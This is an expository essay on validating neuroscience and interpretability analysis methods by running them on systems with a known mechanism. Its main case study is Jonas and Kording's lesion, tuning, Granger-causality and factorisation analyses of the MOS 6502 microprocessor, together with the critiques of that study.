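# Testing analysis methods on systems with a known mechanism before trusting them on brains and trained models

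## What it means to test a method on a system that is already understood

Researchers in neuroscience, statistics and machine learning sometimes test an analysis method by running it on a system whose workings they already know and comparing its answer with the correct one. They do this because they don't have the correct answer for the systems they most want to understand. A neuroscientist might run a statistical procedure on recordings from a thousand neurons and get a diagram of which neurons drive which, but nothing outside the procedure shows whether the diagram is right. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have much the same problem even though they can read every number inside the network. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the true working mechanism of a model trained on natural data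 is rarely available, and that uncovering it is arguably the whole purpose of the method.

A plausible result does not show that an analysis method works. Głąbska, Chintaluri and Wójcik (2016), in *Collection of Simulated Data from a Thalamocortical Network Model*, warn that a result can agree with expectation, common sense and the literature by accident, because the researcher happened to pick a problem on which a wrong analysis looks right. According to *A Review of fMRI Simulation Studies*, data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity) have no ground truth, and simulation may be the only realistic way to get one because few studies can put electrodes inside the skull.

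An *analysis method* is any procedure that turns recordings of a system, or interventions on it, into a claim about how the system works. The system's *mechanism* is its parts, what each does, and how together they produce its behaviour. *Ground truth* is the correct answer about a system, known independently of the method under test. A *known system* is an engineered device, simulation or neural network whose mechanism people understand well enough to supply the ground truth. A *recovery test* runs a method on a known system and scores the output against the ground truth. Usage varies a little. Głąbska and colleagues use "ground truth data" only where they can access the system's complete state at every moment. Lotterhos, Moore and Stapleton (2018), in *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility*, prefer "known truth" for data that researchers have created, and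 keep "ground truth" for measured data that an independent technique has checked.

### Three kinds of known system

Somebody has the plans for an engineered device, or can work them out. The best-known case is the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) treated it as if it were an organism. An earlier team had photographed the chip and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections well enough to simulate it running video games. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, from single transistors up to the cycle in which it reads and carries out instructions, but its designers had no reason to make it resemble a brain.

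A simulation can start with a known mechanism and generate data from it. Głąbska and colleagues simulated a column of cortex and its input from the thalamus, using 3,560 neurons in fourteen populations, and saved the voltages, currents and firing times. From these, anyone can compute what an electrode at a given position would have recorded, apply a method to that artificial recording, and check whether the output can be traced to the neurons that produced the recording. The ground truth is a fact about the model, so it holds whether or not real cortex works the same way.

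Researchers can also build a known mechanism into a neural network. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights or train an ordinary network under a constraint that enforces a predetermined mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) uses the constrained training method to produce transformers, the type of network behind current language models, whose weights and activity look like those of naturally trained ones.

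Some useful tests use a real system that researchers understand only in part. The standard example is spike sorting, which means working out which neuron produced which electrical pulse in a recording. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* describes paired recordings, in which a second probe at or inside one neuron independently records its firing. Paired recordings are laborious to make and usually yield only one known neuron each. Hybrid recordings, in which researchers add artificial firing events to real data, and detailed simulations can provide more neurons whose firing is known.

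### What the methods read and what they change

Most neuroscientific methods start from *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, recorded as a list of times. A neuron's *tuning* is how its firing rate varies with some property of the world, such as the direction in which a stripe moves. A *lesion* destroys or silences part of the tissue so that the experimenter can see what the animal can no longer do.

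In an artificial network, *activations* are the numbers the units take on for a given input. *Ablation*, the equivalent of a lesion, removes or overwrites a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero. An *interchange intervention* is less disruptive. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it would if that component carried the information in question.

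This work produces claims about circuits and features. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. A *feature* is a variable that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in its activations rather than in a single unit. Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

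### The steps of a recovery test

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) go through all the steps of such a test in order. They used a simulated larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving stripes and is driven by a circuit whose equations they knew in full. They recorded 36 units of that circuit for 400,000 samples at one-millisecond resolution.

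The next step is to decide what counts as the right answer, which has to happen before scoring. Lueckmann and colleagues chose both effective connectivity, meaning how much a small change in one unit alters each of the others a moment later, and the way activity dies away after a sudden push. They measured forecasting accuracy separately.

Then they ran the method, an automated search. A language model writes candidate models of the circuit as code, and the search keeps refining those that forecast activity best. They withheld the connectivity score from the search because nobody analysing a real fish would have one.

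The best model from the unrestricted search beat standard forecasting methods by almost an order of magnitude on fresh data from familiar stimuli, but it got the wiring wrong. Units in one layer of the simulated fish take their input from the layer before, whereas in the model they mostly drove one another. The unrestricted models' error also rose sharply on a stimulus that the researchers had kept out of training. When the researchers gave the search a map of which connections exist, without their strengths, the best model's connectivity error fell more than thirtyfold and it reproduced the pattern of excitation and inhibition. This is good evidence that the search can find the signs and strengths of known connections, but it doesn't show whether the search can find the connections themselves, because the researchers had supplied them.

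Last, the testers state the conditions under which the score holds. Lueckmann and colleagues report that they observed every unit, with low noise, in a single circuit for a single behaviour. They also found that access to the visual input matters for any method that learns by forecasting. Without it, even the circuit's true equations forecast worse than a naive baseline, so a search that ranks models by forecasting error would discard the correct one, however much data it used. Testers must also settle the question of *identifiability*, which is whether the evidence singles out one mechanism or fits several equally well, because a score means little until they do.

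Statisticians have long tested methods this way. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) breaks a simulation study into a data-generating mechanism, a target (often a parameter of that mechanism) and a performance measure, which correspond to the system, the right answer and the score. The studies it reviews use between one and about 42 billion data-generating mechanisms. Lotterhos and colleagues add that simulations should capture biological reality, should not match the assumptions of one particular method, and should come with code that others can rerun.

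### What other checks leave open

Checking a method's mathematics shows that the procedure does what its theory promises when the theory's assumptions hold. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on methods for comparing how brains and models arrange stimuli by similarity, separates this check from its main evaluation. An appendix simulation draws data from the normal distribution that the theory assumes and confirms that the tests are valid in principle. The main evaluation uses simulations based on a deep neural network, on recombined signals and noise from real fMRI data, and on calcium imaging from mice. Lotterhos and colleagues complain that many developers test their methods only on data that fit their own assumptions, which generally favours those methods.

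Replication shows that a result is repeatable. If the method has a built-in bias, a second laboratory using it will get the same wrong answer, perhaps with a smaller error bar.

Predicting held-out data, meaning data not used in fitting, is the check that people most easily mistake for recovery. Lotterhos and colleagues point out that several processes can produce the same pattern, so a model can predict the pattern well and describe the wrong process. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measured how often this happens in one setting. The study fitted twenty vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Each network then generated artificial judgements that varied as much as people's do, and all twenty were fitted again to see whether the network that had produced the data would predict new judgements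 best. Over 600 simulations at each data size, the success rate rose with more data but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of trials. Chance is 5%, so held-out accuracy is informative. But choosing the network with the highest held-out accuracy gave the wrong answer more than one time in five, even though the right network was always among the candidates, which can't be guaranteed in experiments on people.

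### A chain of three variables

A small example shows how much the score depends on what counts as the right answer. Let X be a random signal with variance 1. Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1, and Z is Y plus a second independent noise of variance 1. The wiring is X → Y → Z, with two direct links. The variances are 1, 2 and 3, and the covariances are 1 (XY), 2 (YZ) and 1 (XZ), so the correlations are 1/√2, 2/√6 and 1/√3.

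| Pair | Direct link? | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | yes | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Y and Z | yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| X and Z | no | 0.58 | 0 |

Suppose a method links every pair of variables whose correlation exceeds 0.5, and two of the three links it draws are real. Its *precision*, the share of reported links that are real, is 2/3. Its *recall*, the share of real links that it reports, is 1. Partial correlation measures the correlation that remains between two variables after removing what the third accounts for. For X and Z, its numerator is 0.58 − 0.71 × 0.82, which is exactly zero with unrounded values, so the false link disappears. Linking every pair with a non-zero partial correlation raises precision to 1 and keeps recall at 1.

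The score also depends on the cut-off, and at 0.6 plain correlation would also have scored perfectly. For this reason Lotterhos and colleagues generally prefer measures that cover all cut-offs at once, such as *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain correlation has an AUROC of 1 here because both real links outrank the false one. This is a fair measure of the ranking, but someone analysing an unknown system must still choose a cut-off, and without ground truth they can't check that 0.6 works and 0.5 does not.

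If Y is hidden, as happens whenever electrodes miss a neuron, partial correlation has no third variable to control for, so both methods give a correlation of 0.58 and link X to Z. This link is wrong as a claim about direct wiring, which makes the precision zero, but right as a claim about influence, since a push on X does move Z. More data will not help, because these values are already exact. Even when Y is recorded, changing the definition of the right answer can reverse the ranking of the methods. If the right answer includes every pair in which one variable influences the other, directly or not, plain correlation finds all three pairs and partial correlation misses one. Neither method gives the direction of influence, since a chain running from Z to X can produce the same correlations.

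*Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions* (2026) reports simulated tests of a method that has to work out both which target each intervention hit and the dynamics of the sources. With noise-free responses, the method labelled every target correctly in all sixteen cases at each of five values of skull conductivity, which affects how brain signals reach the sensors. It met the criterion for recovery, errors of at most 10%, in all sixteen cases when the skull had the conductivity that the method assumed, and in none at the other four values. Scoring only the labels would have missed these failures.

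### A useful check or a condition of entry

Jonas and Kording's article contains a weaker and a stronger version of the proposal to test methods on known systems. The weaker version is that methods should first be "sanity checked on complex man-made systems". Testing whether a method recovers a known mechanism then provides one piece of evidence among others. If the method fails, researchers learn where it breaks and may keep using it with that in mind. *The Listening Zone of Human Electrocorticographic Field Potential Recordings*, a study of electrical recordings from the human brain, includes a small, routine example. The researchers passed simulated signals with known correlations through their analysis pipeline and found no difference between the input and output correlations. This rules out the pipeline itself as a source of spurious correlations, but it doesn't establish what a correlation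 between two brain signals means.

In its strong form, the requirement is that a method must recover the mechanism of a known system before its conclusions about a brain or a trained model count. Jonas and Kording lean this way when they ask how anyone could expect success on the brain "unless our methods can deal with a simple processor". Phadikar, Li and colleagues (2026) also come close to it in *Data‐Driven EEG‐fMRI Fusion*, a review of 89 studies that combine two kinds of brain recording. They recommend simulation with known sources before any use on real data, though alongside shared benchmarks and comparison with behaviour.

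The strong form takes more work and rests on more assumptions than the weak form. Głąbska and colleagues note that building ground truth takes modelling experience, time and access to high-performance computers, which is often impractical for someone who only wants to check one method, so they published their data. The strong form also assumes that failure on the known system is a reason to expect failure on the real one, and that a good score on the known system carries over to the real one, which is the question of *transfer*. Someone also has to choose the system, the level at which to state the truth and the pass mark. When Y is hidden, whether partial correlation passes depends entirely on these choices.

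## The microprocessor study and the argument from failure

Jonas and Kording began by describing what a good explanation of the MOS 6502 would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include the registers, which each hold one byte, and the arithmetic logic unit, which does sums on what the registers hold. The chip then moves on to the next instruction. Engineers can also explain how the arithmetic unit is built from adders, the adders from logic gates, and the gates from transistors. Most computer science undergraduates learn this, so it is easy to judge how close a method comes to the full explanation.

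The two researchers then recorded from the simulated chip as if it were an animal. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, which gave more than 250 frames of video per game. Nobody could play, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that handles the controls. They say they simulated only the games starting up.

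### Breaking one transistor at a time

To lesion the chip, Jonas and Kording forced each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, to stay switched on. They counted a game as stopped if the chip no longer drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 stopped no games, 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The printed counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.

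The 186 transistors that stopped only one game when disabled, about 5% of the chip, are not specialised for that game. Each helps carry out a simple function, such as adding, that any program can use, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the list would carry over to other games. These transistors would still excite a neuroscientist because they look specialised, and Jonas and Kording joke that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor. The lesions correctly show which transistors each game needs in order to start, but the natural interpretation of why it needs them is wrong.

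### Tuning, causal links and components

A tuning curve for a transistor shows how often it switches on at each brightness of the pixel that the chip has just sent to the screen. Jonas and Kording computed these curves from Space Invaders, the game that sampled the range of brightness most evenly, and counted each transistor's spikes over the preceding 100 time steps. A few transistors had strong tuning, some with a single peak and some with more complicated curves. The researchers knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. They think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. If the chip's activity and the picture both change between stages, a transistor's spiking and a pixel's brightness can rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

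To reduce the number of signals for *Granger causality*, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of nearby transistors in five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. The method compares two forecasts of a signal Y, one using only Y's past and the other also using the past of a second signal X. If σ₁² is the variance of the forecast error without X and σ₂² the variance with it, the strength of the link from X to Y is ln(σ₁²/σ₂²), which is zero when X doesn't help. They used the conditional version, which also gives both forecasts the past of the remaining regions, so that an indirect route through one of those regions doesn't count as a link.

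Engineers know which of these regions feed which. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. In Donkey Kong it also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording discussed individual links and gave no overall precision or recall, so it's hard to tell how much better than guessing the method did. But the false link and the missing one are errors in the kind of claim people use Granger causality to make.

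Non-negative matrix factorisation analyses all the transistors together. It approximates a table of 3,510 transistors by 100,000 time steps as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers, chosen to minimise the squared error. The product represents each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared time courses, or components. Jonas and Kording chose six components because six gave the most interpretable picture, and compared each one with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they knew. One component followed the processor's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading or writing memory.

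Finding components that matched the chip's clock and read-write switch was a real success, and summaries of the study tend to give it little attention. The matching did depend on a list of 25 known signals, which nobody has for a brain. Six components and 25 signals also allow 150 comparisons, and the researchers display particularly interpretable ones. Even if the matches are real, identifying these two signals falls far short of explaining how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

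Jonas and Kording also grouped transistors into types by their wiring, measured correlations among 64 of them, and analysed the rhythms in regional activity. Each time they found structure but learned little about how the chip computes.

### The requirement and the concessions

Jonas and Kording call for sanity checks on complex man-made systems, and say these systems should "share many of the violations of modeling assumptions of the real system". A stand-in for the brain should therefore violate many of the same assumptions a brain does, for instance by having parts that interact nonlinearly and functions nested inside one another. They hope the chip will serve as "a sieve for ideas".

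Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of classic methods, the kind graduate students learn, and allow that newer methods might do somewhat better. They write that the brain is obviously not a processor and that people should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other. They also warn against over-fitting, which here would mean developing methods that explain only chips well. But they don't think the differences between chips and brains excuse the failures, because they see little reason to expect any of these methods to be more meaningful on a brain.

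Many readers have repeated the study's conclusion without its concessions. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), a paper on tinnitus, says that none of the methods could show how the microprocessor works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that the researchers had complete, noise-free measurements and an exact right answer, and adds, "The methods failed anyway."

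### The argument from failure

*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog about the preprint, argues that if methods fail where people know the answer, people should be wary of over-interpreting their results where they know almost nothing. InterpBench applies the same reasoning to methods for finding circuits in neural networks, and other researchers apply it to sparse autoencoders. The argument from failure has four premises and a conclusion.

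1. The chip is no harder to analyse than a brain in the respects that matter to the method.
2. The chip meets the method's assumptions, or breaks them in the way that a brain does.
3. The researchers stated the right answer at the level at which the method aims.
4. They used the method competently.
5. So the method's failure on the chip is a reason to trust it less on brains.

The conclusion has to be drawn for each method separately, since the premises can hold for tuning curves and fail for lesions.

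### Whether the chip is easier than a brain

There are obvious reasons to think the chip is easier to analyze than a brain. Jonas and Kording note that it has one type of transistor with three terminals, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also has far fewer modules and behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can read and change anything in it.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably to the same situation, have spare circuits that step in when others fail, and change their connections with learning. These differences are real, and they strengthen the argument from failure because they make a brain harder to analyse than a chip. In Jonas and Kording (2017), a public question-and-answer session for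 *PLOS Science Wednesday*, Jonas says he thinks the biggest problem with lesioning complex animals is how much function their nervous systems recover, and that he knows of nothing similar in the microprocessor.

Sejnowski objects, more convincingly, that any number of programs can run on the same processor, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?*, a blog post from December 2017, develops this point. Computer hardware is roughly a million times faster than a biological nervous system, so engineers can put much of a computer's behaviour into software. If the hardware were as slow as neurons, they would have to build far more functions directly into it. Damage to one part of a brain should therefore often remove one particular ability, and a century and a half of neurological cases suggests that it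 does. In the microprocessor, damage to one transistor mostly removes every game or none. A reader commenting on the post supposes that the chip is running a simulated neural network that recognises cats. Breaking one transistor could then disturb every simulated neuron, which is more like deleting a gene from all of an animal's neurons than like killing one neuron.

Jonas and Kording reply that localisation of function in the brain is only a rough approximation, and that even in the primary visual cortex neighbouring cells respond in very different ways. The comparison is also uneven, since the neurological cases involve damage to whole regions and the chip experiment broke single transistors. A fairer test would break whole modules. Jonas and Kording concede that lesioning a larger piece, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, although they wouldn't call the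 result understanding.

The objection seems right for lesion studies of brain regions. A general-purpose processor is unlikely to have parts that match particular games, because the games exist in the software. The objection has less force against the tuning result. The displayed transistors were misleading because something else varied along with brightness, and that can happen in any system, with or without software.

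### Whether the chip breaks the same assumptions

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, sets a different condition from Jonas and Kording's. She argues that a test system doesn't have to work like a brain, even in the abstract, as long as it doesn't violate the method's assumptions, because a useful method should work on two species that solve the same task differently. The two conditions support different conclusions. If a method fails where its assumptions hold, something is wrong with the method or its theory. If it fails where the assumptions break in the ways they do in brains, the theory may be fine, but the method is still a bad choice for brains. If it fails because the test system breaks assumptions that hold in brains, we can't conclude anything about brains from the failure.

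Granger causality may be in this last position. Suppose X alternates between 0 and 1 at every tick, and Y copies X one tick later. X is the only cause of Y. But Y also alternates, so its own past predicts it perfectly. Adding X's past doesn't improve the prediction, and Granger causality finds no link. If X is instead a series of fair coin flips and the wiring stays the same, Y's past doesn't help predict Y, but X's past predicts it perfectly, so the method finds the link. The method needs the driver to have some unpredictability of its own, which neurons have and a processor running a fixed program largely lacks.

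The regional signals from the chip were sums over many transistors and much messier than an alternating switch, so this is only a possible reason for the link that went missing in Pitfall. Jonas and Kording did not establish the cause. They do reply more generally that brains also have prominent oscillations that may act as clock signals, so regularity isn't peculiar to chips. That is a fair point about brains, but we would need measurements to know whether the chip breaks this assumption to the same degree as brains do.

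An invented example shows how much the argument from failure depends on the chip being a fair test. Suppose someone initially gives a method a 50% chance of being reliable on brains, and expects an unreliable method to fail on the chip 90% of the time. If the chip is a fair test, a reliable method might fail on it only 10% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability that the method is reliable to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. If the chip violates an assumption that holds for brains, a reliable method might fail on it 80% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.45), or 47%.

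Even someone who rejects the microprocessor as a test case has to account for other evidence against the methods. Lindsay cites several studies of trained neural networks, whose units sum weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, in which the tuning of single units mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists' emphasis on it would suggest. In some of them, strong selectivity was associated with worse performance. Kording also told his questioners that attempts to infer connections from the spikes of simulated neurons had failed in his own earlier work.

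### What survives if the chip is a bad stand-in

Several analyses of the chip gave results that look like published results about brains. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the group of 64 was strongly coordinated. The power in regional activity fell off with frequency in roughly the way that neuroscientists often read as a strong sign of *self-organised criticality*, in which a system keeps itself at a tipping point. Nobody thinks that a processor does this, so finding the same pattern in a brain doesn't establish that the brain does. This conclusion doesn't depend on the chip resembling a brain.

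The differences between chips and brains strengthen this argument, because the less the chip works like a brain, the clearer it is that a pattern found in both can't tell one mechanism from the other. *Brains and Car Engines, revisited* (2017), written by a neuroscientist, describes this as the hardest part of the study to answer and asks what the tools can teach if they basically can't distinguish two such different structures. *Testing our tools* argues that if a digital computer produces brain-like data, the data give no reason to deny that the brain is a conventional computer. That is right, but by the same reasoning the data also give no reason to believe that it is one.

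The conclusion is narrower than the argument from failure. It applies to results that people treat as signs of a particular mechanism, such as a power law. One system that produces the pattern without that mechanism shows that the pattern isn't proof, but how much less weight the pattern should carry depends on how common such systems are. The resemblance is also loose. Jonas and Kording describe the microprocessor's signals as looking "quite a bit like real brain signals" but report no statistical comparison with brain recordings, so a closer comparison might tell the two apart.

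### Whether they asked for the right kind of answer

The claims made with the study's methods are fairly modest when stated carefully. A lesion shows that a part is necessary for a behaviour, and a tuning curve shows that activity varies with some property. Jonas and Kording judged the methods by whether they led towards the hierarchy of fetching, decoding and computing, which even a successful lesion study could not reveal. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in "understanding" that arise when people apply current analysis techniques to large datasets, which differs from testing each method against the claim it is meant to support. Jonas and Kording also discuss Yuri Lazebnik's question about whether a biologist could fix a radio and David Marr's levels of explanation, which set demanding standards of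 a similar sort.

Retellings can make the mismatch worse. *The Giant Hippocampus* faults the analysis of information flow for not recovering the arithmetic logic unit, the instruction decoder and the register file. But Jonas and Kording used their knowledge of the chip to choose the regions for that analysis, so the decoder and the registers were labelled inputs. The method should be judged on whether it found the links between known blocks, because that was its task.

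The December 2017 blog post proposes scoring the lesions differently. A processor is a general computing machine, so the experimenter should break a transistor and then test general computing abilities. In a reply to a reader, the post's author suggests testing abilities such as adding, comparing, and storing and retrieving from memory. Testing a broken chip on Donkey Kong is like testing a brain-damaged patient only on Donkey Kong. The author suspects that many brain lesions would then look like many transistor lesions, either stopping the game from working or not affecting it.

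Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that lesions could have produced more meaningful results if they had been able to make the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step. They didn't do this because neuroscientists can't do it either, since any animal behaviour draws on many functions together. This is a good defence of the study as a picture of current practice, but a weaker defence of the claim that the lesion method failed, because it amounts to saying that the method works badly without a controlled task. A follow-up with custom code running on the chip, which they mention as a future possibility, could test whether the problem was the method or the lack of a controlled task.

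*Brains and Car Engines, revisited* argues that we lack knowledge of what goes into and comes out of each part during real behaviour. Its author expects the computation to "fall out" almost by itself once we have it. The chip study leaves this untested, because none of its methods used the inputs and outputs of the modules, even though the simulator gives the state of every wire. The post itself describes a reason for doubt. Researchers recorded the signals entering and leaving a part of the hippocampus in rodents, fitted equations that turned one into the other, and built a device that restored the animals' memory performance when a drug had blocked that part. But the equations worked for only one task and, as the author says, taught nobody how the tissue does its job in general.

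### Whether they used the methods well

Jonas reports that reactions to the work ranged from "I thought about doing this experiment years ago" to the charge that it only showed he was a bad experimentalist. He says many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used. According to Science News, some of the audience at a 2015 MIT workshop told him he was attacking a straw man.

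The most developed form of the complaint concerns lesions. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* argues that damage in one place changes activity throughout a network, even at sites with no direct connection to it, so the effect of a lesion can't be attributed to the damaged part alone. It also says that researchers tend to assume enough single lesions will overcome this problem, and that Jonas and Kording's exhaustive lesioning tested that assumption.

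If either of two parts, A and B, is enough to keep a behaviour going, breaking only one of them changes nothing. Lesioning each part alone would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the behaviour stops when both are broken. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* describes multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, a method from game theory that uses lesions of several parts together. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be restored. A adds 1 if it is restored first, because the behaviour returns, and 0 if it is restored second, so its share is 1/2, as is B's. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal seemed harmless may be redundant in the same way, and others may have no job during start-up, but single lesions can't show which are which.

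A lesion study with a better design might have done better on the chip, but it would have required far more tests. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and far more groups of three, so practical versions of the method use a sample of combinations or a small number of regions. Brain-lesion researchers were already comparing designs on cases with known answers. *Technical considerations* cites ground-truth simulations by Mah and colleagues, which showed that analysing one region at a time can lead to substantial errors when regions depend on one another. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compares two single-region methods with two multi-region ones, including the game-theoretical method, on 41 simulated cases in which one brain area matters and 50 in which two do. Tests like these measure how well each method answers a precise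 question and can rank the alternatives, which the chip study did not try to do.

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by holding it on, which is more like making a neuron fire constantly than killing it. A part that is stuck on may disturb its neighbours more than one that is off, so holding each transistor off might have given different counts.

They answer such criticism by saying that they meant to test naive use, because naive use is common. That answer works if the conclusion is equally modest. The failure of naively interpreted single lesions is a reason to distrust that approach, which many published claims about brains rely on, but not every method that involves breaking things.

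### Methods that mislead and methods that answer a smaller question

People often confuse the complaint that a method gives wrong answers with the complaint that it correctly answers a narrower question than the one its users care about. The microprocessor study has examples of both, and whether a given result counts as misleading depends on how much someone infers from it.

| Analysis | Careful claim | Result on the chip | Larger claim people may draw | Result on the chip |
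|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-transistor lesions | This transistor must work for the game to start | True | This transistor is specialised for the game | False |
| Luminance tuning | Activity varies with pixel brightness | True | The transistor helps to set the brightness | False for all five displayed |
| Granger causality | One region's past helps to predict another | What the method measures | One region influences the other | Some links right, one false, one missed |
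| Matrix factorisation | A component follows the clock or the read-write signal | True | The components explain how the chip computes | They don't |

Granger causality comes out worst, because most of its users want to make the larger claim that it reveals causes. Kording says that statisticians who work on functional connectivity know they aren't measuring causes, but every experimentalist he has discussed it with wants to read the results as causal. A warning in the methods section won't help much if everybody ignores it. The false link between the two parts of the decoder is evidence that the method misleads when used this way, though a clocked chip may not be a fair test.

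By contrast, nothing Jonas and Kording report from matrix factorisation is false. Three of its components matched real signals, and a user could have learned from it that the chip has a clock. Jonas and Kording attribute its limits mostly to the data, which came from three games and included almost no variety in what the chip was doing, and to the fact that the method can represent only linear relations.

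Lesions and tuning curves fall between the two. The careful claims drawn from them are true, but the larger claims are false, and the data don't reveal the error. Nothing in the list of 186 transistors shows that they aren't specialised, and the tuning curves look as convincing as they would if the transistors did set the brightness. Another experiment would help, such as testing the lesions on a fourth game or manipulating the tuned transistors directly. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Science News that the lesion experiment "gets at the core problem", since researchers can attribute different functions to different brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. His objection is that the question is too narrow, so a more accurate lesion method wouldn't resolve it.

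## Which criteria of understanding a known answer can check

Whether the neuroscience methods failed on the chip depends on what counts as understanding a chip. Jonas and Kording mention several standards before choosing their own, and other researchers have proposed more. A known answer helps to score methods against some of these standards but not others.

### Repairing a system and replacing a part

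Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, suggested repair as the test of understanding. He studied how cells kill themselves, and he remembered a school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. He chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. In his thought experiment, biologists buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stop the music. They end up with a full catalogue of parts, connections and the damage each removal does.

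Lazebnik thinks this catalogue would sometimes be enough to fix a broken radio. If a part is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, a new red part will probably fix it. But an old radio also has tunable parts, and a badly tuned part looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one, so the catalogue would not reveal the fault. An engineer could find it using a circuit diagram, which gives the key values of each component as well as its connections.

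Repair is easy to score because the radio either plays or doesn't, and checking this doesn't require knowing how the radio works. But people can repair things without understanding them, and replacing the whole radio would also restore the music.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, try to close this loophole with a formal definition. They treat a system as a network of nodes, each of which updates its value at every time step from the values of the nodes that feed it. An intervention changes what one node computes at one time step. Anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered the system must supply a program of at most M bits. Given a set of acceptable behaviours, the program must return the smallest group of at most L interventions that produces one of them, or report that no such group exists. It may test at most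 Q groups before answering. The limit on length rules out a program that stores the result of every possible intervention, and asking for the smallest group rules out replacing the whole system.

One example is a network that computes the fast Fourier transform, which works out the frequencies in a signal. If the network has eight outputs, changing a node k layers before the end affects 2ᵏ of them. To alter exactly four outputs, the program picks one of the four, steps back two layers, and checks whether changing that node has the right effect. If the goal is to alter exactly three, the program can immediately rule out any single intervention, because three isn't a power of two. A person who knew only which inputs give which outputs would have no basis for either answer.

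Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general procedure can reverse-engineer every system in this sense. Such a procedure could find the interventions that would give any system a chosen property. If no interventions were needed, the system would already have the property, so the procedure could determine whether any given computer program has it. Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, shows that this is impossible. The proof applies to networks whose nodes can take infinitely many values, and it assumes that the procedure can't run experiments. People can still meet the definition for particular systems, as the Fourier example and several others show.

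Jonas and Kording also mention replacement as a standard. On this view, we understand a part of a system when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and what it does between them so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. The device that stood in for part of the rodent hippocampus came close to this for one task. A tester can score replacement by comparing the system's behaviour before and after the swap. Any component with the right inputs and outputs will pass, even if it works quite differently inside.

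### Levels of description and modules

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why it is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents information and the steps it follows. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, we already know essentially everything about how neural networks work at the implementation level, because they multiply matrices whose entries we can read. Interpretability researchers are trying to explain the networks at the other two levels.

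Lindsay thinks that systems neuroscientists are mostly looking for explanations at the algorithmic level too, although they rarely say so. Her example is the idea that successive visual areas "untangle" images until different views of one object lie close together and apart from views of other objects. People can use this idea to predict the results of new experiments, even though it isn't a quantitative model.

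Jonas and Kording used the engineers' own hierarchy of modules as their standard for understanding the chip. Engineers know which area of silicon each module covers and how its outputs depend on its inputs. Neuroscientists also divide the brain into regions, but mostly by anatomy, and specialists disagree about the borders. Jonas and Kording add that we don't generally know how a region's outputs depend on its inputs.

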